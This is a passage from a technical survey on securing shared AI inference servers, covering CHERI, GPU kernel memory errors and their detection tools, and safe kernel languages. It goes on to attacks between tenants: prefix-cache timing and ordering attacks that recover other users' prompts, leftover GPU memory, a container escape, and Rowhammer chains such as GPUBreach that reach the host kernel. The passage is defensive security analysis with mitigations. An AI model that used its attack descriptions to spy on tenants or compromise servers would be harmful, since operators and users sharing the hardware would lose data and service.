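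A small number of changed lines can also mean weaker protection. SQLite's allocator stores its own records next to each object. To keep the port small, the team let the program's pointers cover those records too, so a faulty program could still corrupt them. Line counts also don't measure how long it took to find the right lines. In one half of Sun and colleagues' benchmark suite, five programs, including the GCC compiler, compiled but then stopped with security exceptions.

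According to Watson and colleagues, more than 70 organisations had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code to CHERI by 2023, including the FreeBSD kernel and a complete desktop. But ports of the libraries that an AI server needs are scarce.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

The CHERI chips closest to market are microcontrollers based on CHERIoT, a small version of CHERI from Microsoft Research with built-in support for temporal safety and compartments. In November 2025, *CHERIoT 1.0* (CHERIoT Platform, 2025) announced that the first ICENI chips, made for SCI Semiconductor, were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would follow in 2026. In September 2026, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026) reported that the company had raised money to scale up production. Two months later, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the ICENI range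 as in development. An AI server contains several small management processors that could use such a core, but the hardware manufacturers decide whether to use one.

Codasip, which designs processor cores for other companies' chips, has a larger 64-bit CHERI core, the X730, that can run Linux. In *CHERI performance (continued...)* (2026), Shaw tested it on a reprogrammable chip at 100 MHz, a small fraction of a server processor's speed. Rewriting basic text functions for the core made some of them up to six times faster, so part of the slowdown in current CHERI benchmarks may come from untuned software. Onsemi bought Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million in October 2026 (Jon Peddie Research, *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million*, 2026).

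Both designs use RISC-V, an open instruction set whose standards body, RISC-V International, is preparing an official CHERI version. In May 2026, the compiler project LLVM added initial support for that version, based on draft 0.9.8.2 of the specification. The specification lists hypervisor support for CHERI as experimental, and a cloud provider would need that support.

No server processor on the market supports CHERI. In October 2026, Meignan--Masson and colleagues described CHERI as available only on research hardware. Morello comes closest to a server processor, but it has only four cores and was never a product. No commercial GPU supports CHERI either. In *CHERI-SIMT*, Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026) added it to a research GPU, and they consider it a viable path to GPU memory safety.

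### The fit with an AI server

CHERI's main advantage over a Rust rewrite is that it can protect old libraries once they are recompiled. Recompiling everything in a vLLM process for CHERI would probably have stopped the out-of-bounds writes in both PyTorch and the FFmpeg decoder. llama.cpp's RPC server would have needed a new protocol, because CHERI does not accept a bare address from a client as a pointer.

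Every library in a fully protected process has to use capabilities, so CUDA's precompiled binaries are as much of an obstacle for CHERI as for Fil-C, and only NVIDIA could port them. CHERI also has a hybrid mode, in which only the pointers that programmers mark become capabilities. Old code can run in this mode, but its pointers are unchecked.

Python is another difficulty. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) found that MicroPython, a small version of the language, ran 1.4 to 2.0 times slower on Morello even after its developers had fixed the worst problems. If an inference server spends 2 ms of CPU time on each step, mostly in Python, a twofold slowdown adds 2 ms, compared with the 6 microseconds estimated earlier for a hardened C++ library. Users would notice the delay only when the GPU had to wait for the CPU. Just-in-time compilers, which generate machine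 code while a program runs, need deeper changes because the code they generate must also use capabilities. In 2023 the port of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, was still in progress.

The largest gap in CHERI's protection is the GPU. A block number in the KV cache tables is a plain integer on the host, so CHERI does not check it, and the kernel that uses it runs on a processor without capabilities. GPUs can also access host memory directly. Stark, Markettos and Moore (2026) note in *All-Caps!* that CHERI needs trusted hardware but not all peripherals are trusted, and they describe a checker that sits around an untrusted device. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) measured an average slowdown of 1.4% for capability protection on a set of hardware accelerators. A GPU vendor would have to adopt something similar to close the gap.

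### Objections and replies

Operators cannot deploy CHERI yet because no server hardware with it is on sale. CHERI's supporters argue that Morello showed a fast chip to be feasible, since it reached its target of 2.5 GHz and capabilities added less than 6% to the area of the processor cores and their caches. That is good evidence for a chip designer, but the most a serving team can do for now is make its C++ portable, for example by using `uintptr_t` correctly.

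Critics also object that CHERI, like Rust's bounds checks, turns a break-in into a crash, which an attacker could cause again after each restart. Supporters consider a crash much better than a leak. Compartments could limit the damage further if the server restarted only the part that failed, but developers would have to design that recovery themselves.

The third dispute is about how many flaws CHERI can prevent. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* quotes estimates that CHERI would have stopped more than 67% of past vulnerabilities at Microsoft and 74% in open-source desktop software, but notes that these needed experimental validation. Inference servers have a different mix of flaws, and at most eight of the 25 in the earlier table were memory errors that CHERI's checks could stop. Supporters reply that compartments also limit the damage from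 attacks that begin with a logic flaw. This works for a video decoder, which needs very little access, but it would do much less for SGLang, because the Python interpreter that unpacks an attacker's pickle already holds capabilities for nearly everything in the process.

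## Experiments on memory safety in GPU kernels

Hardened C++ libraries, CHERI and most Rust code protect the CPU side of a serving stack. The weights and the KV cache are in GPU memory, where kernels usually read and write them through raw pointers. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* states that CUDA C++ is not a memory-safe language.

### Where a kernel keeps its data

When host code (the part of a program that runs on the CPU) launches a kernel, it divides the kernel's threads into blocks, and the hardware runs each block in groups of 32 threads, called warps.

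These threads use three main memory spaces. Global memory is large, and every thread in the program can access it. It holds the weights, the KV cache and the kernels' machine code. Shared memory is a small, fast area on the chip that the threads of one block use to exchange intermediate results. Local memory is private to each thread and holds its stack.

These spaces are less separate than they look because some GPU instructions can access all three. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that an out-of-bounds access in one space can change data in another. One thread can even access another thread's local memory.

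GPU kernels do little bounds checking, for two reasons. A kernel receives raw pointers from the host, so it can check an index only if the host also passes the buffer's length. Checks also take up registers and instruction slots in loops that have to run as fast as possible. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch et al., 2026) reports slowdowns of 17% and 22% in two kernels that checked every access as it happened. Programmers therefore tend to write one comparison at the top of a kernel and rely on the host code for the rest.

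### A tile with 24 invalid lanes

Suppose a kernel adds two arrays of 1,000 numbers in tiles of 256. Three tiles cover only 768 elements, so it needs a fourth, which runs from element 768 to element 1,023. In that tile, 232 lanes (positions in the tile) hold valid elements and 24 are out of range. In CUDA, each lane is a thread:

```cuda
__global__ void add(float *z, const float *x, const float *y, int n) {
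    int i = blockIdx.x * 256 + threadIdx.x;
    z[i] = x[i] + y[i];            // missing: if (i < n)
}
add<<<4, 256>>>(z, x, y, 1000);
```

The bounds check makes the last 24 threads do nothing instead of writing 24 × 4 = 96 bytes past the end of `z`. If a programmer types `i <= n` instead of `i < n`, one thread still writes past the end.

Tests may well miss this error. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA's allocator aligns every allocation to at least 256 bytes. The array takes 4,000 bytes, so the next allocation can't begin before byte 4,096, and all 96 stray bytes land in the unused gap. An inference server, however, allocates the KV cache in large pieces and divides them up itself. If `z` were one request's part of such a piece, the same kernel could overwrite 24 numbers belonging to another request.

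Triton works on whole tiles, so `i` below stands for 256 indices at once:

```python
i = tl.program_id(0) * 256 + tl.arange(0, 256)
a = tl.load(x + i)                 # missing: mask=i < n
b = tl.load(y + i)                 # missing: mask=i < n
tl.store(z + i, a + b)             # missing: mask=i < n
```

A mask marks the valid lanes. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) explains that a masked load puts a fill value in the invalid lanes instead of reading memory, and a masked store skips them. But the mask is optional, and the program above compiles without it.

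Ordinary Rust avoids the problem on a CPU by dividing the array first. Its `chunks_mut(256)` function turns a slice of 1,000 elements into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and no piece contains an invalid element. cuTile Rust, the system that Elibol and colleagues built at NVIDIA and Hugging Face, does much the same for GPUs:

```rust
fn add<const B: i32>(z: &mut Tensor<f32, {[B]}>,
        x: &Tensor<f32, {[-1]}>, y: &Tensor<f32, {[-1]}>) {
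    z.store(x.load_like(z) + y.load_like(z));
}
// on the host:
let z = api::zeros::<f32>([1000]).partition([256]);
```

The last line divides the output into pieces, and each run of the kernel receives only its own. GPU tiles have a fixed size, so the fourth tile still has 256 lanes. The system supplies the mask that discards what the 24 extra lanes store, so the programmer can't forget it.

### Data races

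A data race occurs when two threads access the same data without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. For example, each thread in a block might copy one value into shared memory and then read its neighbour's value. If the programmer forgets the barrier between the two steps, thread 5 may read slot 6 before thread 6 has filled it. Every index is within bounds, so a bounds check does not detect the race.

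Elibol and colleagues describe a bug in a kernel for attention, the operation that reads the KV cache. Attention runs as several parallel "heads", and the kernel was meant to copy each head's results to a separate place in the output. One line left the head number out of the destination index, so all the heads for a given position wrote to the same place. Between 98% and 99% of the output was wrong, and about 8% of it changed between runs. If the missing number had identified the request instead of the head, different users' results would have overwritten each other.

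According to *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (2026), races are hard to find because GPUs run many threads, organise them in a hierarchy and have unusual rules for synchronisation. Static detectors analyse the source code, while dynamic ones record memory accesses as the program runs. NVIDIA's racecheck is a dynamic tool intended mainly for shared memory, whereas the race in the attention kernel was in global memory.

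### What an attacker could do with a kernel error

*Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015) showed that an overflow in a kernel could overwrite a function pointer and redirect the program. But early studies concluded that the usual CPU attacks would not work on GPUs, partly because older GPUs kept return addresses in a hidden location.

Guo and colleagues overturned that conclusion for newer NVIDIA GPUs. They found that the GPU would execute data as code and let a program overwrite its own instructions, both of which CPUs have long prevented. They then set up an image classifier on a cloud server and sent it a malicious request that changed 10% of the weights in the model's first layer. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 0.1%. Servers keep weights in memory between requests, so later users would have received the damaged model's answers.

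A second attack reused code already on the GPU and had much less effect. The attacker could not choose the values written, and accuracy stayed at 88.5% even after the attack had overwritten the whole first layer. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) later found enough reusable code in CUDA's runtime library to perform any computation, so a GPU that refused to execute data would still be open to attack. The paper also found that existing defences are weaker on GPUs. CUDA can place a secret value on the stack to detect overflows, but a failed check doesn't end the host process, so an attacker can keep guessing the value.

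Both groups began with a kernel that contained an error they could exploit. Guo and colleagues added theirs because they had found none in real AI frameworks. The two groups' results show how much damage a kernel error could do, but not how likely a server is to contain one. Kernels can't make system calls, so an attacker who takes one over gains access to the process's GPU memory but not to the host. However, GPUBreach, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, reached the host through flaws in the driver.

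### Errors in real kernels

*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. The researchers wrote down the rules that relate the sizes in operations such as convolution and pooling, then used an SMT solver to find unusual but valid combinations to test. Seven of the bugs were memory access violations, six of them in PyTorch. Five of the seven corrupted memory or read the wrong data without any error message.

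Most of these would be hard to trigger through an inference server. One test pooled a small array into an output 67,108,607 elements wide. With 40 such rows, the output has 2.7 billion elements, more than a signed 32-bit integer can represent. The model's developer normally fixes this width, so a user can't change it by sending a prompt.

Image files give attackers a more direct route to faulty GPU code. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, ran 14 CUDA programs on randomly generated inputs and found 43 bugs. Thirty were in GPU code: 13 out-of-bounds accesses, 12 reads of uninitialised memory and 5 races. Nineteen of the 43 were in NVIDIA's own libraries, and 16 of those were in three libraries that process TIFF, JPEG and JPEG 2000 images. Those 16 bugs included six kinds of out-of-bounds write on the GPU. NVIDIA has fixed all 16, but a server that decodes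 users' images with old versions of the libraries would let an attacker control the input to a faulty kernel.

The remaining three were one race and two uninitialised reads in cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations. The tests found no errors in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because they covered only one example program for each library.

*CuFuzz* (2026), which describes a different tool with a nearly identical name, reports out-of-bounds writes in matrix multiplication and other kernels, and ordinary overflows in the surrounding host code.

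### Coverage and cost of the detection tools

Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's standard tool, inserts a check before each memory access in a compiled program. Its original method only checks whether the address belongs to some live allocation. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the tool caught a one-element overrun of a buffer but missed the same overrun when a second buffer came directly after the first.

CUDA 13.1 introduced a compiler option that attaches the original buffer's base and length to each pointer, which catches this case. The option also reduces the tool's slowdown, in some cases nearly tenfold, but NVIDIA advises against using builds compiled with it in production.

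The option resembles cuCatch, a research tool from NVIDIA. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2023) tested it on 56 small programs, each with one memory error. They also ran Compute Sanitizer on the same programs and estimated results for two other designs, GMOD and GPUShield, from published descriptions.

| Tool | Requirements | Errors detected (of 56) | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer, original method | none | 20 (36%) | orders of magnitude above cuCatch's |
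| GMOD | recompilation | 8 (14%), estimated | up to 2% |
| GPUShield | new hardware | 24 (43%), estimated | up to 2% |
| cuCatch | recompilation and a modified driver | 40 (71%) | 19% |
| CuSafe | existing NVIDIA GPUs | different tests | 13% |
| GPUArmor | new hardware and recompilation | different tests | 2.3%, simulated |

The detection rates depend heavily on the choice of tests. Sixteen of the 56 tests are for overflows in local memory, yet none of the 28 real kernels in the GPUArmor study used local memory. For overflows in global memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache, cuCatch and GPUShield passed all eight tests and Compute Sanitizer passed four. No tool detected an overflow from one part of an allocation into another. This gap is serious for an inference server because an error that crosses from one tenant's cache blocks to another's can stay inside a single allocation.

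CuSafe is the most practical candidate for continuous use. In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues measured a 13% slowdown on 44 programs, including two Llama language models, and only a 0.3% increase in memory use. But if that slowdown held across a whole service, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would need about 130 more to handle the same traffic. By comparison, Google's bounds checks for C++ slow programs by 0.3%. Most operators would do better to use these tools in testing, with sizes that don't divide evenly into tiles, such as 1,000 elements in tiles of 256.

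With GPUArmor, checking could stay on permanently without slowing kernels much, since GPUs can work on other threads while a check waits for memory. It keeps recently used bounds in a small cache on the chip. Ibn Ziad and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, and NVIDIA would have to build it before operators could use it.

### Languages for safer kernels

Rust-CUDA, rust-gpu and NVIDIA's cuda-oxide compile Rust into code for individual GPU threads, though rust-gpu is aimed mainly at graphics programs. NVIDIA's *cuda-oxide* describes the cuda-oxide compiler as experimental and its kernels as "safe(ish)", and AI Beat's *NVIDIA's cuda-oxide Wants GPU Kernels Written in Rust* dates its first release to May 7, 2026. The Rust compiler itself can also produce GPU code. *GPU Offload in Rust* (Drehwald and Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) uses Rust's ownership rules to manage transfers between CPU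 and GPU memory, and reports speeds competitive with tuned CUDA on a set of benchmark kernels.

Rust's borrowing rules are hard to apply to individual GPU threads, because thousands of threads have to write to the same output array. Elibol and colleagues point out that all these approaches still need unsafe code for basic techniques such as using shared memory.

cuTile Rust is the second form. The programmer writes each tile's computation as if it ran on one thread, and the compiler divides the work among real threads. Because the host has already divided the output, each tile can hold the only mutable reference to its piece.

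Elibol and colleagues prove that a kernel in the safe part of the language has no data races. Take any two accesses to the same tensor location, at least one of them a write:

1. They can't come from different tiles, because a tile writes only to its own piece and no other tile can access that piece.
2. If they come from the same tile, both must use its mutable reference, because read-only inputs never overlap the output.
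3. The compiler fixes the order of all accesses through a mutable reference, so these two can't race.

The proof is a pen-and-paper argument that the designer of NVIDIA's tile memory model confirmed. It assumes that cuTile Rust's compiler, its runtime and NVIDIA's lower-level tools work correctly, so all of these remain in the trusted computing base. cuTile Rust alone has about 90,000 lines of code, including tests.

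Bounds still need run-time checks, and the compiler moves each one to where it takes the least time. In matrix multiplication, it proves one of the four checks unnecessary and moves the other three to the host, which performs them once before launching the kernel. An attention kernel keeps four of its nine checks on the GPU, but they run before the inner loop instead of in each of its 256 iterations. This cuts the slowdown from 17% to nothing measurable for matrix multiplication, and from 22% to 2% for attention.

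| Language | What the compiler guarantees | Where errors remain possible | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA C++ | neither bounds nor freedom from races | everywhere | the reference |
| Triton | synchronisation within a tile | missing masks, wrong store addresses | – |
| cuTile Python | synchronisation within a tile | two tiles can write to one place | 96% of cuBLAS |
| cuTile Rust | bounds and freedom from races in safe code | unsafe blocks | 98% of cuBLAS |
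| Rust-CUDA, rust-gpu, cuda-oxide | Rust's usual rules in safe code | unsafe blocks, including for shared memory | – |
| Rust compiler's GPU offload | ownership across CPU–GPU transfers | unsafe blocks, including for shared memory | competitive with CUDA |
| CubeCL | one thread-level kernel language for several GPU brands | races, since ownership stops at the launch | – |
| Descend | types that track threads and memory regions | code outside the language | – |

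Elibol and colleagues did not time the languages marked with a dash. Descend is a research language, and a team that adopted it would have to rewrite its kernels in a new syntax.

The strongest evidence presented for cuTile Rust is Grout, an inference engine for the Qwen3 models. It generated 171 tokens per second with a 4-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang. Of its 25 kernels, 22 are safe, and the other three contain six unsafe lines in total. Grout still calls cuBLAS for its largest matrix multiplications, as the other engines do. The tests also used one request at a time, whereas production servers batch many requests.

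### How request data reaches a kernel

Host code calculates most of the sizes and indices that a kernel uses, so an attacker usually has to get a harmful value past the host first. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis measured how much this protects kernels. On nine programs, they compared giving random inputs to the whole program with passing random inputs directly to its kernels. The direct method produced 16 false alarms, caused by inputs such as null pointers and negative lengths that the host would have rejected. It also missed 8 of the 14 real GPU bugs, some of which begin on the host. In one program, a large image exhausted GPU memory, the host ignored the failed allocation, and the kernel used an invalid pointer.

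Some request data affects kernels directly. The length of a prompt determines how many tiles a kernel runs, and the size of an image can set the dimensions of a matrix, which is the route Guo and colleagues assumed. A token number is an index into a table of vectors, so a server that accepts token numbers from clients has to reject any beyond the end of the table. Someone who supplies a model file can choose many more sizes than someone who sends a prompt.

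None of the 25 inference-server vulnerabilities in the earlier table was an error in a GPU kernel. The number of exploitable kernel errors may be higher than this suggests, because many cause no crash and few researchers have looked for them. Still, on this record, operators have little reason to rewrite working kernels before fixing exposed sockets and parsers. Running Compute Sanitizer in tests and validating sizes on the host take much less work than a rewrite. A team that needs a new kernel anyway could write it in cuTile Rust with little loss of speed, if the kernel's access pattern fits.

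The kernel that writes to a paged KV cache may need unsafe code in cuTile Rust. It takes each destination from a block table in GPU memory, and cuTile Rust allows such writes in safe code only if they stay within pieces of memory assigned in advance. For reads, the bounds check has to stay inside the kernel because the host-side launch code doesn't have the block number. A block number that passes this check could still point to another tenant's block. Before launching the kernel, the scheduler could catch that error by comparing each block table with its own record of which requests may use which blocks.

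## Demonstrated attacks between tenants of a shared model server

Tenants can sometimes spy on each other even when the server has no bugs (such as a block number that points to another tenant's cache). Researchers have done this by measuring KV cache timing and by exploiting physical weaknesses in GPU memory. Other attacks exploited flaws in the software that isolates tenants.

### What tenants share

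Customers of a model API send prompts to the same inference server and share its scheduler, its KV cache and all the software and hardware underneath. Customers who rent GPU time run their own programs, usually in containers. A program called the container runtime sets up each container, which has its own files and its own view of the machine but uses the host's operating-system kernel.

| Arrangement | What tenants share | What separates them |
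|---|---|---|
| One inference server | scheduler, KV cache and everything below | the server's own block tables and checks |
| Processes on one GPU | GPU, driver, host kernel | the host kernel and the GPU's page tables |
| Containers on one GPU | the same, plus the container runtime | the same, plus the runtime's set-up |
| Virtual machines | physical host, sometimes a GPU | the hypervisor and the IOMMU |
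| GPU partitions | one GPU chip | hardware that divides its cores and memory |
| Confidential computing | physical host | encryption that also keeps out the host's operator |

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can access.

An API customer can only send prompts and observe the answers, which is enough for the cache attacks below. The attacks on GPU memory require running code on the GPU. An API customer could gain that ability through a flaw in the inference server, such as SGLang's exposed pickle sockets.

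### Recovering prompts from a shared prefix cache

When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, vLLM and SGLang reuse the cached results. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule for identifying cached blocks of B tokens with a hash function H:

h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B − 1)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1)

Each hash depends on all the text up to the end of its block, but not on which customer sent that text. One customer's request can therefore reuse blocks that another customer's prompt created. Reuse saves computation, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can guess what follows and learn from the delay before the first token whether the guess was right.

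Whole-block matching makes this harder in vLLM. With 16-token blocks, an attacker has to guess all the unknown tokens in a block at once. Two unknown tokens with 1,000 plausible values each make a million combinations. SGLang matches individual tokens, so the attacker could find the two values separately in at most 2,000 guesses.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order of the answers instead of their timing. SGLang can give priority to waiting requests that match the most cached text, so it answers a correct guess before wrong ones. The researchers simulated users of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100 GPU. When the attacker knew the template that an application wrapped around its users' input, the attack recovered all or part of the input in 99% of cases. Without any background knowledge, it succeeded in 95%. In one example, the attack found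 a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested three published attacks on SGLang and measured how often each found its target:

| Attack | Signal | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird, one token | time | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch, a name and a condition | time | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
| OptiLeak, one token | order | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

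The timing attacks work better on larger models, which take longer to process uncached text. The tests favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time and EarlyBird chose from a list of only 467 tokens. With 100 guesses instead of the full list, EarlyBird's success rate on the largest model fell to 21.6%.

A busy server leaks less information through timing. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap between reused and uncached prompts shrank as the request rate rose, because queueing delays hid the difference. The gap was also smaller on an H100 GPU than on an older A100. Load probably gives less protection against attacks that use the order of answers, since the scheduler can reorder requests only when some are waiting.

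Commercial services have shared caches in this way. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the audit found sharing only within a customer's organisation. Providers may have changed their policies since.

### Why correct code still leaks

A token's key and value vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server gets the same vectors and returns the right answer whether it reuses them or computes them again. A proof of functional correctness would hold in both cases, because it covers the results and not the time taken to produce them. Rust's guarantees and seL4's isolation proofs don't cover timing either.

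A stricter specification that barred any block from appearing in two tenants' tables could have prevented this leak. One tenant could not reuse another's work, so an attacker could no longer test guesses against someone else's prompt. Tenants would still slow each other down by competing for the GPU.

A developer who has thought of this rule can enforce it with very little code. Pennas and colleagues separated users in vLLM by starting every request with a token unique to the user. Each hash depends on the one before, so the extra token changes them all. Adding a secret value, called a salt, to the hash has the same effect.

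### The cost of separate caches

Separate or salted caches reduced the success of all three attacks to 1% or less in Yan and Zhang's tests, but the server then had to recompute text that several tenants had in common. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the median wait for the first token rose by 44% to 46%. In a heavier test with the 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches levelled off at about 14 requests per second, roughly 38% fewer than one with a shared cache.

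These losses depend on how much text tenants have in common. Pennas and colleagues found almost no loss when users repeated only their own prompts, but separate caches eliminated reuse when all the repetition was between users. Both papers propose alternatives to separate caches, which gave the researchers a reason to test workloads where separate caches perform badly. An operator should measure reuse on its own traffic before accepting either result.

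Yan and Zhang's alternative, Mirage, keeps the cache shared and checks for many different continuations of the same sensitive prefix. It then delays the answers so that reused text appears uncached. This increased the wait for a prefix under attack from about 150 to 418 milliseconds. If an attacker gets K guesses before the delays begin, and the most likely value of the secret has probability p, the chance of success before then is at most K × p. For a random four-digit number and one guess, this is 0.01%. Once the delays begin, protection depends on how closely they resemble those of real uncached requests.

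CacheSolidarity restricts a prefix once several users have shared it. Its average wait stayed within 5% to 10% of a fully shared cache's, but a correct first guess could still reveal about 3% of the prompts tested. Separate caches are safer for medical or legal text. An operator can recover some of the lost speed by sharing only its own public system prompt and applying each tenant's salt to everything after it.

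### Data left behind in GPU memory

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs let one process read what another had left in local memory. Local memory is the term in OpenCL, a GPU programming system, for what CUDA calls shared memory. In the basic test, one program filled this memory with known values, and on vulnerable GPUs, a second program found those values when it read the memory without writing to it first. The researchers used the same weakness to eavesdrop on a language model's responses.

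Rewriting the model server in Rust would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker wrote the program that read the memory. A proof of the server's code would have helped only if its specification required every kernel to clear its on-chip memory before finishing. The driver or the GPU itself is a better place to enforce this rule, because either can clear the memory before another tenant's kernel starts.

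Clearing this memory should be fast. If each of the GPU's processors has 200 KB of it and clears 128 bytes per clock cycle, clearing takes about 1,600 cycles, or roughly a microsecond. That is far less than the time needed to generate a token, although the delay would matter more on a server that launches many short kernels and clears the memory after each one. Clearing only when the GPU switches between tenants avoids most of that delay.

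### Escapes from containers

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU through hooks, small programs that run with high privileges while the runtime sets up a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in how the toolkit handled these hooks that let a malicious container take full control of the host with a three-line exploit. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw could severely threaten managed AI cloud services, where customers supply their own containers.

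Wiz traces the flaw to a misconfiguration rather than a memory error, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. A functional proof could have, if its specification had included the rule that a privileged hook never runs code chosen by the container. Upgrading the toolkit fixes this flaw. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine also limits the damage from similar future flaws, because an attacker who escapes the container is still inside their own virtual machine.

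### From a flipped bit to the host

Rowhammer attacks access one row of memory cells very rapidly, which can drain charge from the next row and flip its bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to do this on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of other users' models by damaging their weights.

GPUBreach, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in April 2026, goes much further on the same card. The attacker needs only to run an ordinary CUDA program on a GPU whose error-correcting memory is off. The attack by Lin and colleagues has four links:

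1. Rapid memory accesses flip a bit in a weak row of GPU memory.
2. The GPU stores its page tables in the same memory as users' data. The attacker influences where the driver puts a new table, so that the flipped bit changes an address in it. The attacker's program then has access to one of its own page tables.
3. By editing that table, the program can read and change all the GPU's memory.
4. The program forges a message to the driver on the host. The driver copies the message into a buffer with room for 16 elements but does not check how many elements the message claims to have. The copy overwrites neighbouring pointers and gives the attacker control of the host's kernel.

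The IOMMU does not prevent the last step, because the driver needs the GPU to write messages into that part of host memory. Two similar attacks published around the same time, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only with the IOMMU disabled. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is disabled by default in the BIOS.

The third link alone is very damaging to a model server. Lin and colleagues extracted a language model's weights from a running server and recovered secret cryptographic keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS while it was in GPU memory, which a check of the model's weights would not have detected. The change reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, but altered their running time by less than 7%.

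### The link that safe code would have broken

The fourth link is an ordinary memory error. In safe Rust, a bounds check would have stopped the copy at the end of the buffer. A failed check inside an operating-system kernel could still crash the machine, so the driver should also reject the message before copying it. Compiler-enforced bounds in the existing C code would also have caught the overflow, with much less work than a rewrite.

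Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them, so the buffer was not an isolated mistake. Some of these places have checks, but only in debug builds. The researchers recommend copying all data from the GPU to a separate buffer and then checking the copy, because a compromised GPU could change a message in shared memory after the driver had checked it.

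Trying to prove that the code had no run-time errors would also have exposed the overflow, as long as the proof allowed for any possible message from the GPU. If the engineers had assumed that GPU firmware always sends valid messages, the faulty code would have passed verification. That assumption probably looked reasonable before GPUBreach, since only NVIDIA's privileged components were supposed to write those messages.

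No software proof covers the first link, because such proofs assume that memory keeps the values stored in it. Software can still make the second link harder by keeping page tables physically apart from user data. Engineers could prove that a driver maintains this separation, but only tests on real chips can show whether it is wide enough.

Safe driver code would have protected the host but not the data on the GPU, because by the third step of the attack, the attacker could already read the weights and every tenant's KV cache.

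### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can detect and repair errors. *GPUHammer* found that ECC on the A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and took up 6.5% of memory. *GPUBreach* found that two cloud providers left ECC off by default on such cards.

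ECC stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, but members of the same research group have since defeated it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The A6000's ECC protects every 16 bytes with one extra byte. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three can look like one, in which case the GPU makes the wrong repair and reports no error.

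With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that it did not detect. Combined with the driver flaws from GPUBreach, the triple flip led to full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors are also harmful, because each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. An attacker who causes about one an hour could keep a cloud machine out of service for around 5.5 hours a day.

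The full attack with ECC on has been shown on only one A6000, with no other tenants, after four days of preparation. GPUThor flipped bits on four workstation GPU models with GDDR6 memory, but not on the newer GDDR6 cards it tested or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in most large AI accelerators. HBM is therefore the better choice for untrusted tenants, although future attacks may succeed against it.

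According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, NVIDIA now recommends that operators enable both ECC and the IOMMU, prefer data-centre GPUs and monitor memory errors. Updating the driver does not fully remove the problem.

### Partitions, confidential computing and dedicated GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some GPUs into partitions with their own cores and memory. Lin and colleagues list its effect on GPUBreach as unknown because MIG is mainly available on server GPUs, where nobody has demonstrated the bit flips the attack needs. They also list the effect of confidential computing as unknown.

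Confidential computing protects a tenant mainly from the machine's operator, by encrypting the tenant's memory and letting the tenant verify which software is running. It does not stop a prefix-cache attack, because the inference server inside the protected environment still shares its cache among tenants. The GPUBreach paper cites research showing that messages between CPU and GPU can leak information under confidential computing.

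Neither Rowhammer paper measured how much partitions or confidential computing reduce throughput, but memory sizes give a rough idea of the effect of partitions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model takes 24.3 GB in Pennas and colleagues' tests. One copy on a 40 GB GPU leaves 15.7 GB for all tenants' KV cache. If the GPU were split into two 20 GB partitions, neither could hold the model, so two tenants who wanted separate copies would need a second GPU.

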